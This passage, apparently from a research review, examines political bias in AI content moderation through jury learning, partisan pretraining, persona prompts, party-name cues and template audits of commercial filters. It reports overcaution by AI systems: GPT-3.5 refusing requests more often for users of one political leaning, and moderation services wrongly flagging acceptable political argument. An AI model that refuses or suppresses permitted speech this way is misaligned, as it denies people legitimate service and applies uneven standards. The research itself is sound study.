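It is less clear that the models learned each party's norms. The labels record a comment's attitude to LGBTQ+ people, not whether it should be removed. The model trained on Republican labels also produced some odd results, such as a positive label for a comment calling transphobia nothing to be ashamed of and a negative label for one defending transgender soldiers. Some Republican raters may have misread the question and labelled whether they agreed with a comment instead of whether it was favourable to LGBTQ+ people, in which case the model learned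 their mistake as if it were a political standard.

### Predicting each rater

A platform can also train a model to predict each rater's answer and combine the predictions later. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. About three of 18 raters had labelled each post for hate speech. The model converts a post into a numerical representation, from which 18 small output layers each predict one rater's answer. These layers share the rest of the model, so everyone's labels help it predict the answers of a rater who labelled few posts. The majority of the 18 predictions becomes the verdict.

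The method predicted the raters' majority label a little better than a model trained directly on majority labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for the majority-label model. Compared with that model, precision rose from about 50% to 59%, while recall fell from 69% to 60%. Results were mixed for emotions in Reddit posts, where some raters had labelled too few examples for the model to learn from.

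For moderation, the predicted split may be more useful than the slightly better verdict. If p is the share of the 18 predictions that call a post hateful, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is zero when they all agree and 0.25 when they divide evenly. It averaged 0.049 on posts where the model got the majority label right and 0.170 on posts where it was wrong, so a platform could send posts with high predicted disagreement to human reviewers. The method keeps the information that a different decision rule would need, but if the platform takes a majority of the predictions, the minority is still outvoted.

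### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person who runs the moderation model decide whose predicted answers count. That person describes a jury, for example six conservatives and six liberals, and the system estimates its verdict:

1. A model trained on the ratings from Kumar and colleagues' study predicts how toxic each individual rater would find a new comment, from 0 to 4. It uses the comment's text, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to, much as a film service predicts what a customer will like.
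2. The system fills the 12 seats with randomly chosen raters who fit the description, and averages their predicted ratings.
3. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same make-up and takes the median of their averages. A result of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic.

The jury's makeup can change with the subject, so that more women judge comments about women. The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse a verdict. If pₖ is the number of seats group k has now and pₖ* is the number it would have on the new jury, the system minimises Σ(pₖ − pₖ*)² while keeping 12 seats and requiring the opposite verdict.

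On comments that weren't in the training data, jury learning's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. The improvement was largest where the standard classifier did worst. Jury learning cut the error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters. A version that used only raters' groups had an error of 0.81. Most of the gain therefore came from learning about individuals, which is a reason not to treat "a conservative" or "a woman" as a predictable kind of juror.

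Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors found in the original data and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. The shares of liberals and conservatives did not change significantly, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a politically different jury would decide.

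On average, the new juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, mostly those the raters had disagreed about more. Some of these differences probably came from using a different kind of model rather than from the choice of jurors. The researchers did not separate the two effects by comparing the new juries with one that mirrored the original raters. They also did not test the new verdicts in a live community.

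Methods that predict individual raters tend to be least accurate for dissenters, whose judgments a majority vote already discards. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, compared 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. The algorithms included the method with a separate output for each rater, but not jury learning. An increase of one standard deviation in a rater's disagreement with others raised the squared error of predictions for that rater by about 2.5% of its maximum possible value. Predictions were not significantly better for people who had supplied more ratings, so asking dissenters to label more posts may not solve the problem.

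Some disagreement is also noise. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites research in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. A model that preserved every disagreement would preserve those mistakes too.

### Adjusting a model without retraining it

A newer approach leaves the language model as it is and corrects its answers. Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, used two open models to classify tweets as left, centre or right. One of them, Qwen, called nearly everything left. The researchers trained a small add-on that takes the model's internal representation of a tweet and calculates two numbers. One of them, s, shifts the answer between left and right, and the other, g, shifts it from both sides towards the centre. If z is the model's original score for a label, the new scores are:

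- left: z − s − g/2
- centre: z + μg
- right: z + μs − g/2

Here μ, which lies between 0 and 1, limits how much the add-on gives back to the centre and right. Accuracy rose from 45% to 66% for Qwen and from 47% to 67% for Llama 3.

A platform could in principle run one large model and store a small correction for each rater or community, which would take far less computation than retraining. But the experiment tested judgments of a tweet's ideology, not decisions to remove posts. It also used the dataset's shared labels rather than individual raters' labels, so it hasn't shown that a correction can reproduce one person's standard.

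### Whether choosing a jury only moves the political choice

One objection to jury learning is that whoever picks the jury still decides the outcome. Gordon and colleagues largely accept this, acknowledging that choosing racist jurors will produce a racist model and that a platform could use its jury to avoid taking a position or to escape blame. They reply that a standard classifier already has a jury, the people who happened to label its data, but users can't see it. In the data they used, that jury was 74% white. They want platforms to publish the make-up of their juries and let the public try out alternatives.

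The reply is convincing about the hidden jury, but the method doesn't require a company to publish which jury it chose. If a company did, some complaints would be easier to check. A conservative whose post was removed could ask whether a jury with a few more conservatives would have kept it up. If even an all-conservative jury would have removed the post, then how the seats were split between the parties was not the reason.

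Publication would not settle which jury is fair. A platform could give the parties equal seats, or match the jury to the country or to its own users, and these juries might well return different verdicts. Xu and Jurgens regard whose perspectives to preserve as a question of values that better modelling cannot answer.

Ten of the 16 moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study gave priority to the groups that the sample comments targeted. That principle is hard to apply to the bathroom video on Facebook. Some people would say the post targets transgender people and want them on the jury, while others would say the dispute is about women who use the bathroom and give those women the seats.

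## How training and instructions give a model a political leaning

Pretraining text or instructions can give a moderation model's verdicts a political leaning, regardless of which raters the platform hires.

### Partisan text before the labels

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, traced political bias from training text to the finished classifier. They used RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often turn into a classifier. They assembled six text collections of similar size, three from news (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning) and three from Reddit forums (left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning). After filtering out potentially hateful material, they continued RoBERTa's pretraining on each collection separately. Then they trained the original model and the four left- and right-leaning versions to detect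 hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples and settings for all five. Any consistent difference between the classifiers should therefore come from the added text.

Overall, the added text hardly mattered for hate speech. Balanced accuracy, which averages a classifier's accuracy on hateful and on innocent posts, was 88.7% for the original model and between 88.3% and 88.8% for the partisan versions. The gaps were wider when the researchers scored each target group separately (scores in percent):

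| Group the posts target | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The left-leaning versions scored one to two points higher on posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues also concluded that right-leaning versions tend to be better at recognising hate against dominant groups, but that pattern is less consistent. On posts about men, for example, the version trained on right-leaning news scored best and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored worst. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean more flagging, because a classifier can improve by catching more attacks or by wrongly flagging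 fewer innocent posts.

For misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with falsehoods from right-leaning outlets and missed more from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times. The right-leaning versions did the reverse. Both right-leaning versions accepted a passage about Donald Trump's claim that crime was reaching record levels, and both left-leaning versions accepted a claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint.

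The samples behind the misinformation result may be tiny. The left-news version's scores on right-leaning outlets include 96.30%, 93.10% and 82.35%, which match 26 correct answers out of 27, 27 out of 29 and 14 out of 17. If those were the samples, one item could move an outlet's score by three to six points.

Feng and colleagues proposed combining models with different leanings. Their combination scored 90.2% on hate speech, while the best single model scored 88.8%. But they compared it only with single models, and combining several copies of a non-partisan model might also have improved the score.

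Later work supports the first link in this chain, that ordinary training text has a political slant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined three model families, Pythia, Falcon and OLMo 3, and found a political skew that shared data can't fully explain, because their training collections don't overlap. Human feedback after pretraining is another possible source. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), the dominant explanation for chat models' left-libertarian answers is the Western liberal values of the people who give that feedback.

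### Giving a model a political role

A persona can shift a model's politics without any retraining. Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues (2024), in *SubData*, used personas to look for the pattern that Feng and colleagues had found. They gave three fairly small open models 20 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning personas each, and had every persona judge 25,000 statements about ten groups. They compared the two sides with an odds ratio,

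OR = [L / (1 − L)] / [R / (1 − R)]

where L and R are the shares of statements that the left and right personas flagged. A ratio above 1 means that the left personas flagged more.

In all three models, left personas flagged more statements about every group than right personas did, much as if the threshold for flagging had been lowered. The researchers had expected left personas to flag more hate against minorities and right personas to do the opposite. With Mistral, the model that responded most to personas, left personas flagged 52% of statements about white people, compared with 44% for right personas.

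This result narrows the earlier finding but doesn't refute it. Bernardelle and colleagues changed the prompt rather than the training text, and measured flag rates instead of scores against labels. They also suggest that small models may be unable to play a political role with much nuance.

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* included larger models and found more partisan behaviour. Its researchers had six models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 synthetic personas, such as schoolteachers and political activists. The test has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and it places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, the researchers chose 400 extreme personas, 100 from each corner of the compass, and a separate set of 400 from the far ends of the economic axis. The models then took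 on these personas to classify posts or memes.

Personas barely changed overall accuracy in most of the models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.808 without a persona and 0.813 with one. The exception was a small model that judged memes, whose accuracy fell from 0.638 to 0.573. Flag rates changed more. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 31.5% of 10,000 posts under authoritarian-right personas and 36.7% under libertarian-left ones.

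The published precision and recall imply that the libertarian-left personas flagged about 520 more posts, of which roughly 210 were hateful and 310 innocent according to the dataset's labels. Accuracy fell by only one percentage point because the extra correct flags mostly offset the extra mistakes.

Partisanship was clearest on 688 Reddit statements that attacked political groups. The dataset labels all of these statements as hateful. The table gives the odds ratios for left personas relative to right personas.

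| Group under attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged more under left personas whoever the target was, as did the models in Bernardelle and colleagues' experiment. In the two larger models, personas on each side flagged attacks on their own camp more often. Under left personas, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 70% of the attacks on liberals and 63% of those on right-wingers. Under right personas, it flagged 51% and 76%, respectively.

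The ratios compare the personas only with each other, so they don't show which side moved further from the model's ordinary behaviour. Because every statement was labelled hateful, the test also couldn't measure how often a persona flags legitimate criticism of a party, which is probably the mistake that worries political users most. The exact ratios may not hold for other posts, since the seven categories share only 688 statements, however many personas judge them.

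Personas disagreed far more about these political attacks than about general hate speech. For Llama-3.1-70B, chance-corrected agreement on general hate speech was 0.88 between personas from the same corner and 0.84 between personas from different corners. On the political attacks, it was 0.58 and 0.41, respectively. Even personas with similar politics often reached different verdicts, so assigning a model a political persona does not give a platform one consistent political standard.

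Small models were also harder to steer in other experiments. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025), a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model strongly tended to call political tweets offensive under every persona, including one meant to play offensiveness down. Debevc and colleagues found that larger models separated political roles more clearly on the compass. But when they tested hate speech detection on 13,320 posts, personas had a modest effect compared with the model's size and the group under attack.

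Safety training may also limit a persona's influence on a model. Companies usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, while some developers release "uncensored" models with little such training. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared the two kinds on hate speech. The heavily aligned models were right 69.0% of the time and the uncensored ones 64.1%, and personas had less influence on the aligned models. These results contradict the reasonable expectation that uncensored models would be more objective moderators because they have fewer built-in moral rules.

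The size of that accuracy gap is uncertain. In the paper's first version, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) reported 78.7% for the aligned models and the same 64.1% for the uncensored ones. The comparison also doesn't isolate safety training, and in the 2026 version they write that their results describe censorship as developers deploy it. *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) even concluded that alignment training made models worse at detecting obvious racial slurs. The two findings could both be true, because that paper concerns blatant language, whereas Selvaganapathy and Nasim averaged over explicit and implicit hate.

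Resistance to political personas is useful if a platform worries that someone will tamper with its prompt. But a model that ignores every persona may still apply one side's standard to everyone, so resistance is not evidence of neutrality.

### Party names and facts about the user

A prompt can include a political cue, such as a party's name, without assigning the model a role. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated an experiment that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had run on human coders in 2018. It used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Each model classified every statement five times, once without a party name and once each with the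 name of the Greens, the Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party and the far-right Freedom Party.

Adding the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and the Social Democrats' name raised it by 6.7 points. The Freedom Party's name raised the chance of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. The People's Party's name had a smaller negative effect, statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for differences between statements.

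The human coders had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. The models also seemed to react more strongly. In an analysis that treated models and people the same way, the Greens' name raised positive labels by 46 points for models and 22 for people. The 46 differs from the 13.9 above because it comes from a different statistical treatment of the same answers, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

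Vallejo Vera and Driggers argue that models learn from their training text the contexts in which a party's name usually appears. If so, the prompt supplies the name and the training supplies its associations. Using those associations can be reasonable. "Modern and objective" is vague, and a reader who knows that the Freedom Party wrote it has good reason to expect a restrictive policy. But a moderation model that used party names this way could give two users different verdicts for the same words. This could happen with the prompt that Meta's researchers tested, because it included the user's bio and recent posts, which might name a party.

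An older experiment shows that a model can react to a user's politics without being told to. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) opened conversations with GPT-3.5 with a short biography of an imaginary user, then made a sensitive request. The model refused requests for a conservative argument or policy 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal users. It refused liberal requests 68% of the time for conservative users and 40% for liberal users. It also treated fans of American football teams with conservative supporters as somewhat more conservative. The experiment tested whether a model now several generations old would refuse to write something, so the percentages can't be used to predict how a current model would moderate posts.

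### Whether a working moderator leans

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* tested LLMs using personas. Based on the results, Gianluca Demartini, who led the research, warned of "an underlying risk that LLMs will lean towards certain perspectives" when they identify hateful comments, as quoted in the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026).

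The experiment supports only the claim that writing a political role into a prompt can tilt the model's verdicts. The researchers deliberately picked about 400 of the most extreme personas from 200,000, and a platform has little reason to tell its moderation model to be a far-left activist. Ordinary policy prompts might still carry a milder political slant, but the researchers didn't test any. Determining whether a deployed moderator leans politically by default would require auditing it as it normally runs.

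The published figures do allow an estimate of how readily the models flagged posts without a persona. If a dataset has h hateful posts, and a model makes E errors, of which m are missed hateful posts, then

posts flagged = h + E − 2m

For these 10,000 posts, h is about 2,180. The reported accuracy gives E, and the reported F1 score then gives m. For Llama-3.1-70B, E is 2,200 and m is about 400, so the model flagged roughly 3,580 posts.

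| Model | No persona (estimate) | Authoritarian-right personas | Libertarian-left personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 35% | 28.9% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | about 32% | 29.1% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | about 36% | 31.5% | 36.7% |

In all three models, the flag rate without a persona was closer to the rate with libertarian-left personas. This is only weak evidence of a left-wing default, because two models can flag the same number of posts without flagging the same ones. All the rates in the table are well above the 22% of posts labelled hateful in the dataset, so the models may just be overcautious. Llama-3.1-8B also flagged more posts with no persona than with either kind, which suggests that adding any persona changes its behaviour.

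The choice of model can affect how much content is flagged far more than the political persona the model is given. In Bernardelle and colleagues' experiment, Llama flagged 49% of 25,000 statements on average, while Qwen flagged 20% of the same statements. Switching from right to left personas changed Llama's rate by less than two percentage points and Qwen's by about one. A platform that replaced its model to save money might change its effective standard far more than one that added a political persona.

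### Why questionnaire scores are weak evidence

Many claims that language models are left-wing rest on questionnaires like the Political Compass Test. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that the test's results depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. The test has no neutral option. When the researchers didn't force a choice, even the most compliant of ten models failed to give a valid answer to about a quarter of the statements, and several models gave no valid answers or almost none. Most earlier studies had avoided invalid answers by ordering the model to pick an option, so they recorded opinions that the model might not otherwise have expressed.

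Small changes in wording also shifted the models' answers. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, moved it from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social axis, both of which run from −10 to 10. Across ten such rewordings, each of the two models Röttger and colleagues tested moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same compass. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". In total, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Answers changed again when models could reply in their own words.

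A score near the centre is especially hard to interpret, because a model answering at random ends up there on average, just as a moderate would. Debevc and colleagues showed this after reconstructing the test's hidden scoring rule from 372 random sets of answers submitted to its website. The smallest model they tested scored near the centre, and its individual answers pointed left or right no more consistently than coin flips. Telling a model to be a centrist didn't necessarily move its answers to the centre. The instruction mostly softened the tone of the largest Gemma model, which gave "strongly" agree or disagree answers to about a quarter of the statements instead of more than half, but most of its answers still pointed in the left-libertarian direction.

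The scores still make it reasonable to say that many chat models give left-libertarian answers to questionnaires. GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten rewordings, and most of Debevc and colleagues' models leaned the same way on average over 300 variations of the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing Rozado's finding that models lean in a consistent direction across different questionnaires.

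A model's political compass score is weak evidence of how it will moderate. A statement such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" has no obvious bearing on whether a post breaks a rule. The axis labels can also mislead. The libertarian-left personas had the highest flag rates in all three text models, though the word "libertarian" might suggest they would remove less. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa by six points on the social axis, from 2.97 to −3.03, while its balanced accuracy on hate speech rose by only 0.04 percentage points. How well the model handled particular groups did change, but a compass score wouldn't have shown which groups were affected or by how much.

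Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where people will use them and limiting any conclusions to that setting. Some newer tests use material closer to what a moderator reads. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) changes the politician named in a sentence and checks whether the model classifies the sentiment differently. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) collects controversial posts by real politicians from rival blocs and compares how often a model supports or opposes each bloc's posts. However, a model can oppose a politician's post and still correctly decide that it breaks no rule.

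## Testing a model with the same sentence about different groups

Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial moderation model's training data, but they can often test the model with two sentences that differ only in the group they name. If "Democrats are dishonest" reliably gets a higher hate score than "Republicans are dishonest", the group's name must be causing the difference.

To do this at scale, a researcher writes templates such as "[group] are dishonest", fills the blank with each group's name in turn, and averages the differences. For groups A and B and n templates,

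gap = (1/n) × Σ [s(template i, A) − s(template i, B)]

where s is the model's score for the completed sentence, or simply 1 if the model flags it and 0 if it doesn't. Here is an example with invented scores.

| Template | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[Group] are dishonest" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| "[Group] are stupid" | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| "I can't stand [group]" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

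The gap in scores is 0.10, but its effect on users depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the model flags two of the three remarks about Democrats and none of those about Republicans. At 0.35, it flags two of the three remarks about each party. An audit that reports only average scores can therefore make a platform look more or less even-handed than it is.

If the templates are insults, the group with the higher scores gets more protection, but if they are harmless, people who write about that group lose more legitimate posts.

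### The audit that began the public dispute

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Brian Chau argued in a column for UnHerd (2022) that the company's content filter would treat uncomfortable facts about groups as hate. A few months later, measurements of the filter turned such suspicions into a public dispute. Rozado (2023) combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 templates to make 6,764 sentences about each group, then ran them through OpenAI's moderation system as it stood in January 2023. He reported the results in *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that promotes economic choice.

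The system was more likely to flag a remark about liberals than the same remark about conservatives. It also flagged remarks about Democrats more readily than those about Republicans, and remarks about women more readily than those about men. Rozado got similar results with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on a few unusual words.

The political effects were smaller than the headline finding might suggest. Differences between eight ideological labels accounted for 6.6% of the variation in scores and differences between four party labels for 2.4%, compared with 7.8% for differences between men and women. These small percentages could still reflect a consistent tilt, because most of the variation comes from how widely the adjectives differ in severity.

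A group's rank depended on the label used as well as its political side. All the political labels were in the lower half of Rozado's ranking of 78 group names. The fair comparisons are between labels of the same kind, such as the two party names, and in those the label for the left scored higher. But "conservatives" ranked above "Democrats", and "right-wing people" ranked above "leftists", so a researcher who had tested only those pairs would have reported the opposite bias.

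The Daily Caller News Foundation described the test as feeding prompts to ChatGPT, but the sentences went to the separate moderation system. The same brief also tested ChatGPT itself on 15 political questionnaires, 14 of which classified its answers as left-leaning. That finding is about a different model, so it can't confirm the result for the moderation system.

### What OpenAI had taught its filter

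OpenAI had used templates of this kind to train the filter. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, explain that early versions classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. To correct this, the researchers wrote templates that tended to trigger the filter, such as "[subject] is selfish". They labelled the result hateful when the subject was a demographic group, such as "Latino", and safe when it was an object, such as "black blanket".

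The filter was meant to learn that a sentence might be hateful only when it contains both a negative word and a group's name. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised its score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551 out of 1, on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds.

This training contrasts groups with objects rather than with each other, so it doesn't teach the filter to treat Democrats and Republicans alike. Whoever draws up the list of groups also decides which insults become examples of hate. Chau suspected that discrimination law had shaped the filter more than any employee's politics. If the list followed the categories in that law, that would help explain why political groups ranked so low in Rozado's test. It would not explain why Democrats ranked above Republicans, since neither party would be on the list. That difference may have come from the filter's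 other training text. Markov and colleagues couldn't fully remove a bias that gave higher hate scores to text containing the word "gay", and they blame internet data for it.

A later audit allows a check on how well the templates worked. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at text that a moderation service should have left alone. For each identity group they calculated

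suppression = false positive rate for text about the group / false positive rate for all text

so a value of 2 means that a service wrongly flags text about the group twice as often as text in general.

OpenAI's service scored 0 on artificial template sentences about men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians and disabled people, and 0.1 on those about other religions. It scored 3.59 on sentences about LGBT people and 1.83 on those about straight people, so the training evidently failed for sexual orientation.

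The near-zero scores are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they appear. On a collection consisting mostly of real online comments, the same service's figure for non-Christian religions was 2.19. Real comments about religion are harder to judge than short artificial phrases, which may explain part of the difference, but one would also expect such a difference if the model had been trained on templates. A company that knows auditors use this test can train for it, and its model may then pass without treating ordinary posts any more equally.

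### Seven systems and 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran a much larger version of the test in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. Each of their hateful sentences began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and one of 55 hostile phrases, such as "are a plague on society". Most sentences then added an incitement, ranging from the vague "and we need to act now before it's too late" to the extreme "and they need to be exterminated". This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, or 7,668 per group. Positive and neutral sentences brought the total to about 1.3 million.

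They sent the sentences to seven systems. Two, from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, were moderation endpoints, which are services built to score text for violations. Four were general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large), and the last was Perspective API. The table gives average hate scores for two of the groups, and the differences are calculated from those averages.

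| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

Mistral Large averaged 0.739 for "woke people". Scores for identical sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.417 to 0.943 across systems.

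Mistral's endpoint gave almost any hostile sentence a high score. Its average across all 125 groups was 0.943, the same as its score for "woke people", so that score doesn't show that it especially protects them. Comparing the scores for Christians and "woke people" within one system gives better evidence of unequal treatment. OpenAI's endpoint stands out on this comparison because it scored hostility towards Christians 0.397 higher than the same hostility towards "woke people".

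A critic who expects OpenAI to favour the left would not have predicted that result. The most likely explanation is that hate speech rules usually protect religion but not political outlook. The comparison is weak evidence of left or right bias, because Christians are not the conservative counterpart of "woke people", a label that critics use more than the people it describes do.

The systems' scores are harder to compare with one another because the endpoints return a confidence that the text is hateful, the general models rated each sentence from 1 to 10, and Perspective API measures toxicity. The endpoints also have different thresholds. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the pattern of flags that Mistral's endpoint flags anything above 0.629 and OpenAI's anything above roughly 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag a score of 0.5.

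OpenAI's average of 0.417 for "woke people" is just above its own threshold, but its scores varied so widely that the average doesn't show how many sentences it flagged. The general models' scores are even harder to interpret, because the score at which they began to flag sentences varied by group. Mistral Large began flagging at around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people" but at around 0.5 for Asians. Attacks on one group can therefore score lower than attacks on another and still be flagged as often.

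A post with a low hate score might still be removed. Nearly two-thirds of the hateful sentences ended with a strong incitement or a specific call to action. OpenAI's moderation scheme has a separate category for threats and support for violence, but Fasching and Lelkes analysed only hate speech. A call to exterminate "woke people" might get a modest score for hate and still break the rule on violence.

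The results hold up well when the prompt is reworded. Before the main experiment, Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences with each of the four general models. Each model's agreement with itself across the prompts was above 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Models' answers to political questionnaires were much less stable when Röttger and colleagues reworded the questions.

### Which kinds of group get the most protection

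The systems gave the highest scores to hostility based on sexual orientation, race and gender. The table has eight of the twelve types of group that Fasching and Lelkes tested. The spread is the standard deviation, so a higher figure means scores varied more.

| Type of group | Average hate score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 | 0.194 |
| Race | 0.786 | 0.231 |
| Gender | 0.769 | 0.223 |
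| Religion | 0.737 | 0.246 |
| Disability | 0.719 | 0.252 |
| Immigration status | 0.686 | 0.270 |
| Ideology | 0.557 | 0.280 |
| Interest group | 0.500 | 0.311 |

On average, ideological groups get about 30% less protection in the test than racial ones, but the gap would probably be smaller if the test had used only neutral names. Judging by the published list of groups, 15 of the 20 terms for race are slurs, as are 5 of the 8 for sexual orientation and 6 of the 9 for gender. The political terms include "Nazis" and "fascists", and most people would not expect a moderator to object to calling either group evil. The averages therefore partly measure how systems react to slurs and to unpopular movements.

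Mistral's and OpenAI's endpoints also disagreed about positive sentences. Mistral's gave scores above 0.99 to praise for white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave about 0.02 and 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives because the sentences contain no hostility, but a platform that bans praise for hate groups would count the low scores as the mistakes. Mistral's endpoint also gave positive sentences about Republicans an average score above 0.1, but it did the same for blind people and white-collar workers, and 0.1 is far below its threshold.

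Newer models have since replaced the general models in this study, so its exact scores are weak evidence about current products. But the results varied between systems, which matters to any platform that buys moderation from someone else.

### Artificial sentences and real posts

Swapping the group named in a sentence is a fair test only if the rest of the sentence keeps the same meaning, and in many templates it doesn't. For example, the experiment included both "All immigrants need to go back to where they came from", which is a familiar attack, and the same sentence about Republicans, which is just strange.

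Hartmann and colleagues state this as a condition of their own test, which was part of their audit of five commercial services. They avoided words with insulting connotations and used 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one. They made 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs from real posts. For each pair, they subtracted the hate score of the text mentioning the marginalised group from that of the text mentioning the dominant one. A negative result means the text mentioning the marginalised group received the higher hate score.

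The results were negative for most groups, most strongly for LGBTQ people. The average difference was −0.24 for the word "gay" and −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ label. Text about Latinos, however, usually scored slightly lower than the same text about white people. The differences were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, probably because a sentence already near the top of the scale has little room to rise.

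OpenAI's service appeared the least biased of the five. It may have improved since the version Rozado tested, but the two results are only loosely comparable because none of the eight marginalised groups in this audit was political.

Swapping group names can also miss a bias that other tests detect. When Hartmann and colleagues measured ordinary error rates, Google's service did badly on text about Muslims, yet replacing the word "Muslim" had little effect. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the errors. A political audit could fail in the same way if a model treats "Democrats" and "Republicans" identically but reacts to "gun rights" or "defund the police".

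Comparing ordinary error rates across groups is reliable only if the posts are labelled correctly and posts about different groups are equally hard to judge. An extreme result is still worth noticing. In a set of 400 statements about Jews, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385.

Proebsting and colleagues' work on real comments gives some support to complaints from more than one political side. The five services they tested included Claude and Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta. Both had their highest suppression figures for text about white people, at 1.97 and 2.33 respectively. Perspective API had its highest for text about LGBT people, at 1.58. These figures are for text about a group, regardless of who wrote it, so they don't establish that any service penalised white or LGBT users.

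Proebsting and colleagues also read 50 comments per service that had been labelled acceptable but that the service had flagged or given a high score. Politics came up in 42 of the 50 comments for OpenAI, 35 for Claude, 26 for Llama Guard, 25 for Google and 6 for Perspective API. Many were argumentative, and several also dealt with religion or expressed bias against a group.

This is probably the paper's most relevant finding for political users, because it suggests that overcautious moderation heavily affects political argument. But the researchers counted any mention of a political figure, system or ideology, without recording which side the comment took. The samples also don't show how much of the acceptable text was political to begin with. If most of it was, a service that made mistakes at random would produce a similar count. The result for Google's service also follows partly from its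 design, because politics is one of the categories it scores.

### Whether party should count like race

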